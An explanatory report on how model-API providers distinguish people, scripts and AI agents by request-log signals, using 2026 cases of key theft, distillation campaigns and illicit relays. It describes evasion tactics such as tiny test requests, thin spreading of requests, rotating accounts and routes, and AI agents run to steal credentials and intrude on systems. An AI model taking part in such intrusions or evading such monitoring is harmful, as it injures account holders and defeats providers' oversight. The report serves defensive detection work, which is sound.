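# Telling human, scripted and AI agent users of model APIs apart by their behaviour

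## Model APIs, their users and the idea of a baseline

A model API is an interface through which software sends requests to an AI model and receives its answers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models this way, to customers ranging from one person with a chat program to a bank running thousands of automated jobs. The sellers have to keep thieves out of customers' accounts and stop customers from breaking the terms of service. One way to do both is to learn how each account usually behaves and look for changes. Heavy traffic at all hours used to be a good reason to investigate an account. During 2026, though, AI agents (programs in which a model chooses the next step from the results of earlier ones) came to produce a great deal of such traffic for honest customers. It is now much less clear how well behaviour distinguishes a stolen account or an abusive program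 from an ordinary agent.

### One API call

To call a model API, a customer's program sends a web request to a fixed address. The request's header contains a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, and its body contains the name of a model and the text it should answer. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the provider uses the key to identify the customer's organisation and workspace, a division of the organisation's account that keeps projects and budgets separate. The provider also limits the organisation's requests and tokens per minute and its monthly spending. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* documents an option to receive the answer in pieces as the model generates it. The response includes a unique request ID, so that the provider and customer can later find the same call in their records. OpenAI's arrangement is much the same, with "projects" in place of workspaces.

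The bill depends on tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes. A sample response in a 2025 documentation page from Anthropic lists 2,095 input tokens and 503 output tokens. On the 2026 rate card from Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a call of that size would cost

(2,095 × $10 + 503 × $50) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.046,

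or just under five cents. A customer who can wait for the answer can submit the same request as part of a batch, at half the price. Input that the provider still holds from a recent request, known as cached input, costs only 25 cents per million tokens on the same rate card. That discount matters a good deal for agents, which send the same material again and again.

Each call also leaves a record that is informative even if nobody reads the text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies. The researchers had no access to prompts or answers and worked from the time of each request, the model, the token counts, the response speed, and whether the customer's program streamed the answer, cancelled it or used tools. Monitoring an account's behaviour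 starts from records like these.

### Three kinds of operator

The operator of an account is whoever or whatever decides on the next request. For example, a lawyer who has put her API key into a chat program asks about a contract clause, reads the answer, perhaps takes a phone call, and types a follow-up. She is the operator, although the program sends the requests.

A scripted client is a program whose author fixed its sequence of requests in advance. For example, a retailer's server might sort product reviews by sending the day's 40,000 to a model API at 2 a.m. every night, each preceded by the same instruction. Because the answers don't change what the server sends next, it can send many requests at once or submit them all as a batch.

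The third kind of operator is an AI agent. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent program sends the model this instruction and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running the tests. The model replies with a tool call to open a particular file. The program opens the file on the developer's machine and sends back its contents. The model then replies with a change to make and a call to run the tests. The test fails in a new way, the program sends back the result, and the exchange continues until the test passes or the agent stops trying. This is a closed loop, meaning that the program sends each request only after it receives the previous reply. Nobody knows at the start how many requests the task will take.

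OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) scores each API key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys at 0.5 or above count as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. In October 2026, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and human keys 6. Agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, against 1% for human keys, and the median gap between their requests was 8.5 seconds, against 47. These differences are partly a result of the scoring, since OpenRouter sorted the keys by some of the same signals. Agentic keys also averaged about 86,200 tokens per request, against 3,500 for human keys. This may be a more independent comparison, but OpenRouter names only some of its seven signals, so request size could be among them.

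According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), agents' requests are so large because an agent sends its whole context again at every step, including its instructions, the tool definitions, the files it has read and the results of all earlier tool calls. In September, cached input made up just under 90% of agentic tokens, and the model's output about 1%. On human keys, output was around 12% of tokens, because people mostly want text to read.

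This scheme has no class for scripts. The retailer's review sorter calls no tools and has single-turn conversations, so it resembles the lawyer on those two signals, and only the pace of its requests distinguishes them. Some of the keys that OpenRouter labels human are therefore probably scripts. OpenRouter cautions that the labels describe how a key behaves and don't identify who or what is using it.

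Human and agent use also overlap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they did not. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes in early January. Experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, yet they interrupt it more often than beginners do, in about 9% of turns. Requests from a single API key can therefore follow a person's timing between turns and the agent's timing within each turn.

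Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it makes the product. It cannot reliably group requests into sessions for agents that customers build themselves, so the study of the public API counted single tool calls. The provider would receive the developer's test repair as separate requests, possibly mixed with requests from other jobs on the same API key.

### Operator, authorisation and rules

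Even a provider that could tell perfectly which keys an agent was using would still have to find out whether the account holder authorised the use and whether the provider's rules permit it. People often confuse these three questions, usually by treating "bot" as if it meant "intruder" or "abuser". The combinations below show how the answers can differ.

| Case | What operates the account | Did the holder authorise the use? | Do the rules permit it? |
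|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's coding agent repairs its software overnight | AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| A firm's agent collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, against the provider's terms | AI agent | Yes | No |
| Someone pastes a stolen key into a chat program | Person | No | No |
| Someone gives a stolen key to a coding agent | AI agent | No | No |

A perfect agent detector would flag both a firm using an agent to repair its software and a firm using one to copy the model, and it would miss a thief who types requests by hand with a stolen key. Reading the requests would not fully solve the problem, because using a stolen key breaks the rules even if the requests are harmless. The thief may only want to fix his own code at someone else's expense.

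A working key does not show that its user is authorised, because it works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes personal keys, which act as a particular user, from service account keys, which act as a named piece of automated work, and recommends the latter for anything shared. An older type of key belongs to a workspace and is not tied to a user or service account. Round-the-clock traffic is less surprising on a service account key than on a personal key. But the type of key shows only whom the customer meant it for. If a developer leaves a key in the code of a web page, any visitor can read and use it. Customers can reduce the damage by using keys that expire, replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens, or limiting the network addresses from which a key will work.

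Corporate security has long made a similar distinction. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* distinguishes malicious insiders, who misuse their authorised access to a network, from compromised insiders, whose stolen credentials make an outsider look authorised. Both get past checks that only validate credentials.

### Baselines, and why automation was a warning sign

A baseline is a statistical description of how an account, or a group of similar accounts, normally behaves. In its simplest form it is an average and a measure of spread. Suppose the lawyer's account sends 60 requests on a typical working day, with a standard deviation of 15. The usual way to express a departure is

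z = (today's count − average) / standard deviation.

A day with 75 requests gives z = 1, which is not unusual, while a day with 900 gives z = 56 and probably warrants investigation. A working system would track many such quantities together, including hours of activity, request size and choice of model. For an account with no history, it can use a baseline from a peer group, a set of similar accounts.

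User and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA, is security software that does this for the people and machines on a company's network. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2015. The "entities" are things like servers and routers, which earlier products had left out. As IBM describes it, the software gathers records from many sources, builds the baseline, compares current activity with it and gives each departure a risk score. A few rapid failed logins get a low score, while odd downloads by a user who is also plugging in several USB drives get a higher one. Low scores are still worth keeping, since several together can point to a slow attack. IBM's account explains how UEBA is meant to work, but it is weaker evidence of how well UEBA works, because IBM sells security software and gives no error rates.

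A baseline detects change, and whether the change is bad is a separate judgement. Automation used to make that judgement easier. People sleep, read before they reply and type slowly. If an account with a person's habits began to send requests every few seconds through the night, somebody had connected its key to a program, and that somebody was plausibly a thief. Honest customers ran programs too, since APIs are made for software to use. But a script like the retailer's does much the same thing at the same hour every night, so a baseline can come to include it within weeks.

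This reasoning works poorly for agents. A developer who installs a coding agent may go from dozens of requests a day to thousands, with far more tokens in each and some of the work running past midnight. A thief using the developer's key with the same agent would cause much the same jump. The account may not settle into a new routine afterwards, because an agent's workload depends on its task. Such jumps are no longer rare. In a 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic put the average user's time with the tool at 20 hours a week.

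### How much traffic comes from agents

OpenRouter has the best current figure for model APIs. By its classification, agentic keys sent 79% of all tokens on the platform in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, and they first overtook human keys in early February. In November they accounted for 54% of spending but only 21% of requests, so whether a monitoring team finds agents in the minority or the majority depends on whether it counts requests or tokens. Neither share is quite right for deciding which accounts to investigate, because a few very busy keys can dominate both.

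OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, put its traffic at roughly 1% of the world's use of AI models, according to SaaStr, a publication for software companies. At the time, the platform expected to handle about 28 trillion tokens a week, and by late November it was handling 250 trillion. Its customers want to switch easily between models, and they may use agents more, or less, than a single provider's customers do.

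Website traffic from AI agents is also growing, though these measurements count visits to web pages, not calls to models. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm HUMAN Security found a 7,851% rise in a year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. That growth started from a very low base, and agents were still a tiny percentage of total traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research. Another security firm, DataDome, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents on its network in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5%, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In a survey of 300 leaders in American financial services, described in the same article, 40% said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate AI assistants.

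### How to measure a detector

Research on telling these users apart often uses four measures of error. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 accounts are compromised, meaning someone is using them without permission, and a detector flags 40 accounts, including 8 of the compromised ones.

- The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 32 of 990, or about 3%.
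- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 8 of 40, or 20%, and it falls as bad cases become rarer even if the other two rates stay the same.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random innocent one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the alert threshold. For the same reason, a high AUC does not show how many innocent customers an analyst would have to check on an ordinary day.

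## The cases that have to be separated

Abusive accounts behave in different ways, so a detector that catches one kind may miss another. Incidents from 2026 show fairly well how key thieves, illicit resellers and companies that copy a model behave. Most of the evidence comes from model providers and security firms, which have some interest in the threat looking serious, and it covers abusers in much more detail than the honest customers who resemble them.

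### How thieves find and test keys

Thieves often find keys left in readable files. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reported on a test of leaked credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Of the credentials the researchers tried, 88% still worked, and 768 keys gave full control of an account. AWS sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock, so a thief with the right AWS credential can call a model at the account holder's expense.

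Stolen credentials can be used within seconds of the theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) ran decoy servers with files that seemed to contain AWS credentials. These were canary tokens, whose only function is to raise an alarm when someone uses them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo, sending its requests under false names, collected seventeen sets of credentials. Ten seconds later, it made nineteen calls to Amazon's cheapest text model. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another credential and tried the same model ten seconds later. In all, hrbrmstr counts 53 stolen credentials in the study's summary and 52 in the text.

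The ten-second gap is documented for only two of these thefts, and AWS refused every model call because the credentials had no permissions. The study therefore shows how fast a thief can test a key, but not what happens after a test succeeds. In an earlier experiment, the security firm Entro posted working AWS keys on public sites, and GBHackers (2025) reported that strangers began to use them after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Thieves may have become quicker since then, but Entro's thieves also had to find the keys on a public page first, while the program that tried the decoy servers' keys got them directly from those servers.

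Testing a stolen key leaves few traces. O RLY CYBER (2026), a social media account that summarises security research, describes the sequence that the monitoring company Datadog found in AWS logs. The thief's tool looks up the key's owner, lists the available models in several regions, and sends a prompt such as "ping" with the answer capped at four tokens. Some tools also check the account's remaining credit. Even at the Claude Mythos 5.1 rate quoted earlier, a four-token answer costs two hundredths of a cent, so it won't trigger a spending alert. Google investigated a group that requested a single token per key, and *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that the victims' detection tools missed these tests.

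The test comes from a new address and often from a program that the account has never used. A customer trying out a new key on a new server would look much the same, although customers rarely begin by listing every model in every region. A cloud company such as Amazon can see that listing, but a company that sells only its own models may receive just the tiny request.

The type of operator can change during a single theft. In Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, a script checked that a key worked and a person then explored the account through a web browser. Entro suggests watching for both scripted and manual activity, including the sudden use of a machine's credential in a browser.

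### What thieves do with a working key

Google calls the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during the year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes its main figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thief. The security firm Sysdig had already estimated in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) that the cost could exceed $100,000 a day, but Google's figure is stronger evidence because it comes from charges that investigators saw.

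*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, an average of over 17 a second. At the price of the earlier sample call, 500,000 calls would have cost about $23,000, so a daily bill of $100,000 or more would require more calls or much larger ones.

A baseline should catch a jump of this size on an account with settled habits, but some thieves avoid this check. Sugue describes an attacker who created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see what the victim was being charged. A baseline for each service account would have almost no history behind it. Careful customers also use short-lived credentials, so using them is not suspicious in itself.

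In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the model service, and the thief switched it on. Any use is therefore a reason for alarm for the victim, but to the provider it looks like an established cloud customer starting its first AI project, which the provider hopes customers will do.

Other thieves run up only small charges on stolen keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. Over roughly three weeks, they used one stolen key to break into a French retail chain, probe another company's identity platform and work on their own online shop for stolen payment cards. Much of the work on the shop was software development, so those requests could have come from an honest programmer.

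Thieves also use stolen keys to pay for automated attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a tool that the security firm Bitsight found for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, sets a budget and gives the agent a list of targets. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. A buyer can use the budget setting to avoid detection by keeping each key's spending below the level that would trigger an alert. Reading the requests is only partly useful for identifying these attacks, because companies hire security testers who also run agents against their systems, with permission.

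### Agents that hunt for keys

Some attackers now also use AI agents to steal credentials. In November 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team described attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, against LiteLLM and Dify, two applications that store keys for model providers. The evidence comes from MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. It is good evidence of the attackers' methods, but it does not show how many real companies lost keys. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* covers a related tool that attackers used to search for AWS credentials. Google had reported in September that a criminal used a set of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*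 (2026).

Amazon has also had to judge whether an intruder was an AI. *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives two of Amazon's clues. The intruder made no typing errors, and it needed only fractions of a second to deal with unfamiliar tools. The second clue is better because a script also makes no typing errors but usually can't cope with a tool its author didn't expect.

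Speed can also make an AI agent look like a script. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 AWS calls in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. A language model cannot read a result and choose the next step that fast, so the agent had probably started a script or sent many calls at once. AWS's logs would then show a scripted burst, while the company supplying the agent's model would see a much slower closed loop. The whole intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four AWS accounts.

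### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In a distillation campaign, someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model, in violation of the provider's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

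The requests were often harmless when read one at a time. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Such a prompt became evidence of a campaign when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Part of the evidence against MiniMax was that it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

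Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only 667 per account over the whole life of the campaigns. Later campaigns were larger, but some spread their requests just as thinly. The averages below use counts that Anthropic published during 2026, several of them given as "more than" or "nearly". The first row comes from an accusation against Alibaba that Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported, and the other rows come from the September report.

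| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

The lawyer in the earlier example sends 60 requests on a normal working day, which is higher than three of these five averages. The figures for active accounts must be higher, because the operators replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them and few would have lasted the whole period. Even so, a limit on requests per account would have to be so strict to stop the Moonshot or Xiaomi campaigns that it would also block a great many honest customers.

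Rapid growth could explain the difference between Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba, an earlier one of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June and a September one of over 151 million from May to July. If the first campaign ran at a steady 640,000 exchanges a day, about 23 million of the 151 million came before 6 June. That leaves 128 million for the remaining 56 days, or 2.3 million a day, which fits a peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September. The numbers of accounts are harder to compare because the 25,000 covers 45 days, the 3,500 applies to the peak, and the September report describes two pools of accounts but gives a size only for the first, nearly 5,000.

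The totals also rose steeply for DeepSeek, to over 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, and for Moonshot, to over 23 million from May to July. These totals may not measure the same activity as the February ones. Anthropic says both companies had begun to pass some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and to save the answers for training.

The requests that DeepSeek passed on came from real people using coding agents, so their timing, tool calls and subject matter were genuine. This makes them much harder to detect than the requests in Alibaba's campaign, which all included a fixed prompt telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags. A provider can search for a repeated instruction like that.

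Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and an agent sends this reference back as the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and asked Claude to turn them back into text. Ordinary customers have little reason to move a reference into an unrelated session, so this is better evidence than any count of requests.

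### The government advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). Anthropic's September report covers all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies date the campaigns back to late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the ways the companies disguised their traffic, which include using one account from many network addresses and sending requests through cloud companies and resellers that remove identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. The agencies describe the Chinese government as "likely" aware of the campaigns, which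 is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the agencies accept that distillation is also a common and legitimate practice.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Only the providers hold the full logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind a given account. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory makes the general claim more credible, and Google has also seen extraction campaigns against its own models, some exceeding 100 million prompts, according to Techzine.

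### Relays

A relay is a service that passes many people's requests through accounts it controls. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how illicit relays, usually called "transfer stations", work. A customer buys credit from the relay and sets a program to send requests to the relay's address instead of the provider's. The relay's software, often a free package such as new-api, replaces the customer's credential with one of its own keys, rotating among them, then forwards the request and deducts the cost from the customer's credit. The provider sees the relay's accounts and doesn't learn who the customer is.

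Relays sell access well below the official price, so an operator who bought tokens at full price could not profit. Unit 42 says many operators therefore use stolen keys. In some of its cases, attackers had added a stolen credential to a relay within minutes, and the victim's charges came to nearly $1 million. Google describes a similar trade. One relay offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million in charges for a victim, according to Sugue. The trade also has suppliers, and Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day, in a campaign that searched for exposed AI systems and resold access to more than 30 model providers.

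Many of the customers are ordinary developers who want cheaper access. Others want access from countries where the provider does not sell the model. Their harmless requests help hide the rest. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. According to Anthropic's September report, some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

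Mixing also happens within one account. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had produced the application in about an hour. A baseline is of little use on such an account, because the account has hardly any history and sudden changes of topic, language or pace are normal when so many people share it.

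Even the requests of a single relay customer can be hard to interpret. A Chinese app studio used relays to run AI characters on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April, the characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic reports that the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. The studio's false claims to its users made this a fraud, and the API logs don't contain those claims.

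Some relays keep copies of their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime used transcripts from such sellers, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. A lab that buys transcripts sends the provider no requests for them, so the only traffic to detect comes from the relay and its customers.

### Honest look-alikes

When an account's owner starts using a coding agent, the account's traffic changes in much the same way as when a thief runs an agent on it. The network address is of limited help in telling the two apart, because a developer who moves an agent from a laptop to a rented server will also start sending requests from a data centre address, as many thieves do.

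Batch jobs look more like distillation. The retailer that sorts 40,000 reviews a night sends more requests from one account than any of the campaigns above averaged per account, and each request begins with the same instruction. Answer length can help tell the two apart, because a sorting job needs only a word or two per review, whereas someone training a model usually wants long answers that include the reasoning. Answer length would not rule out distillation for a company that uses a model to write detailed reports on thousands of documents.

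A benchmark run is even harder to separate. If a research group asks a model 2,000 test questions ten times each, it sends 20,000 similar requests from an account that was quiet the week before. The requests all cover a narrow set of skills and may well ask for step-by-step reasoning. The group is also likely to start within a day of a new model's release, as MiniMax did. One difference is that a benchmark repeats the same questions for each model and then stops, while a distiller keeps needing new ones. Safety researchers are also hard to separate. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and a team testing the model's defences could plausibly send the same set.

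Authorised resellers behave almost exactly like illicit relays. OpenRouter passes on requests from many unrelated customers at all hours, and any company that builds a chat feature into its product does the same on a smaller scale. These businesses differ from illicit relays mainly in having a known owner, stable servers and an agreement with the provider. An honest reseller can also carry abusive requests, and the joint advisory lists such services among the routes that distillers used. A provider that blocked a whole reseller would cut off its honest customers too.

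Links between accounts have innocent explanations too. A firm that spreads one queue of jobs over several keys will produce the same pattern as DeepSeek's accounts, with synchronised requests and a shared payment method. This is benign coordination, meaning similar or synchronised behaviour by honest accounts.

The table shows how each case would probably change the logs. The rows for abusive cases are based mainly on the incidents above, and the rows for honest cases on how customers usually set up such work. "Match" means that an entry for an honest case resembles the abusive case named in that row's first column.

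| Case | Volume | Timing | Origin | Content | Links to other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive: thief tests a key | A few tiny requests | Seconds or minutes after the theft | New address and program | "Ping", lists of models | Same address may test many keys |
| Abusive: thief runs an agent on a key | Rises, sometimes up to a set budget | Closed loop at any hour | New address | Attacks, or ordinary coding | Often none |
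| Abusive: relay uses a stolen key | Very large, sudden jump | Many requests at once, at all hours | The relay's servers | Unrelated topics and languages | Other stolen keys at the same relay |
| Abusive: distillation campaign | Often modest per account, huge in total | Synchronised; shifts to new models quickly | Proxies and resellers | Repetitive and narrow, or real customers' sessions | Shared payment methods and prompts |
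| Abusive: relay uses false accounts | High, or spread thinly over many accounts | All hours | Proxies, changing addresses | Unrelated topics and languages | Up to thousands of accounts |
| Honest: customer tries a new key (compare a thief's test) | A few tiny requests (match) | Soon after creating the key | Known address, or a new server (match) | A greeting or "ping" (match) | The customer's other keys |
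| Honest: new coding agent (compare a thief's agent) | Sharp rise (match) | Closed loop at any hour (match) | Known address, or a new server (match) | Coding (match) | Often none (match) |
| Honest: batch job (compare distillation) | Large on one account | Regular hour, or one burst | Stable | Repetitive and narrow (match) | The firm's keys may move together (match) |
| Honest: benchmark run (compare distillation) | Large, then stops | Soon after a model's release (match) | Stable | Repetitive, may ask for reasoning (match) | Usually none |
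| Honest: authorised reseller (compare a relay) | High (match) | All hours (match) | Stable, known servers | Unrelated topics and languages (match) | Several keys with one known owner |

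## Choosing signals from the request log

A provider's request log can record much more than the time and size of each call. The table lists eleven signals, with a rough estimate of how much each helps answer the three questions about an account: what kind of operator is using it, whether its holder authorised the use, and whether the rules permit the use.

| Signal | Kind of operator | Authorisation | Permitted use |
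|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between requests | Helps, but agents overlap with people and scripts | Only as a change from the account's past | Hardly |
| Daily and weekly rhythm | Helps a little | A shift in hours can matter | Hardly |
| Requests in flight | Separates one person from parallel jobs | A sudden rise can matter | Hardly |
| Input and output length | Helps; agents send much and get short answers | Only as a change | A little; distillers often want long answers |
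| Reuse of earlier context | Helps | Only as a change | Hardly |
| Tool definitions and results | Best evidence of an agent | A new set of tools can matter | Sometimes, as with attack tools |
| Retries | Hardly | Refusals for lack of permission can matter | Hardly |
| Model choice | Hardly | Trying many models can matter | A little; distillers move quickly to new models |
| Client software | Helps if the client is honest | A new program can matter | Hardly |
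| Network origin | Hardly | Among the best evidence | Matters where the provider bars some countries |
| Topic | Hardly | A change of subject or language can matter | Best evidence |

No signal does well in all three columns. Timing is the easiest to record, but it mainly helps identify the kind of operator. An API receives only finished requests, so it can't record typing and mouse movements as a website can.

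### Closed and open loops

The gap between two requests is hard to interpret without knowing whether the sender waits for each answer, as the coding agent does in its closed loop. An open-loop sender sends requests without waiting, either on a schedule or when something outside prompts it, as a relay does when its customers' requests come in.

The type of loop does not match the type of operator. The lawyer and the coding agent both run closed loops. The retailer's script also runs a closed loop if it waits for each answer before sending the next review, but it runs an open loop if it sends all 40,000 without waiting.

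The log shows the difference in the number of requests in flight, meaning requests that have started but not finished. A single closed loop never has more than one. If several loops share an account and all of them are always busy, a rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives their number:

workers = requests per second × (answer time + pause before the next request).

If an account sends two requests a second, and each loop waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second, the account has 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 loops running at once. They could be eight workers of one script or eight relay customers. This calculation works less well for agents, because their pauses depend on what their tools are doing.

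### The Chutes trace

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published records of 6.12 billion requests to Chutes, a platform that runs openly available models and customers' own versions of them. The requests came from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026 and went to 9,174 models. Each record gives a coded user ID, the model, the start and completion times and the token counts, but not the prompt, session or API key. Without the key, two programs on one account look like one.

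Users sent about 19,400 requests each on average, but most sent relatively few. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) analysed three one-hour samples from the trace, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts that sent at least ten requests. The ten largest accounts in each sample carried 77% to 87% of the traffic. The busiest sent up to 410,049 requests in an hour, or about 114 a second. Nixon and colleagues suggest that such heavy users may be proxies, programs that route requests among models, or agents. The trace shows what real traffic looks like, but because nobody has labelled the accounts, it can't be used to test how well any signal identifies an account's operator.

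About half of repeat requests arrived within 0.1 seconds of the same user's previous request to the same model, and about 80% within 10 seconds. The median answer in Khilar's sampled hours took 7.4 to 7.9 seconds, so most of the requests that came within 0.1 seconds can hardly have waited for the previous answer. They must have come from open loops or from many closed loops at once. But a handful of accounts sent most of the requests, so these figures mostly reflect those accounts. A single user's typical gap was on the order of minutes for most of the year. It fell towards early 2026, which Nixon and colleagues attribute partly to the spread of agents.

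### Why an agent's gaps vary so much

The time from one agent request to the next includes the time the model takes to generate its answer. It may also include time spent running a tool or, if the agent has finished its turn, waiting for a person. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured all three using the logs that the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep on the user's machine. The data cover 43 developers and about 357,000 model calls between September 2025 and June 2026.

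| Part of the gap | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generates its answer | 5.7 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Tool runs | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Agent waits for a person | 1.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 46.7 minutes |

The provider knows how long its own model took, so it can subtract that from the time between requests. Tool time and the user's time are harder to separate. Most tool calls finished almost at once, but the 4% that lasted over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. A test suite that runs for two minutes leaves the same gap in the provider's log as a developer who reads for two minutes.

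The developers were the researchers themselves and people around them, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but a much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent from a single day. The median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime, and most idle spells lasted between one and ten minutes. People using chat programs naturally pause for similar lengths of time. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the median pause before a person's next message was 74 seconds, according to Khilar, close to the 84 seconds for which the agents in TraceLab typically waited.

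Benchmark runs understate how much an agent's timing varies, because nobody interrupts them and their tasks are small. In the coding runs recorded for *AgentServeSim* (2026), 99% of tool gaps were under 18.6 seconds, whereas the 99th percentile in Zhu and colleagues' data was 3.6 minutes. A provider that relied on benchmarks to learn how agents behave would find many ordinary software builds suspicious. *AgentReplay* (2026) points out that a change in how long a tool takes also changes when the next request arrives. A customer's gaps will therefore change if they buy a faster test server, even though the operator is the same.

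The last entry in a request, either a tool's output or a new user message, often shows whether the preceding pause was spent running a tool or waiting for the user, and it is a better clue than the pause's length. It can mislead, because a message that the developer types while the agent is still working arrives together with the next tool result. The customer's software also writes both kinds of entry, so a dishonest customer can present one as the other.

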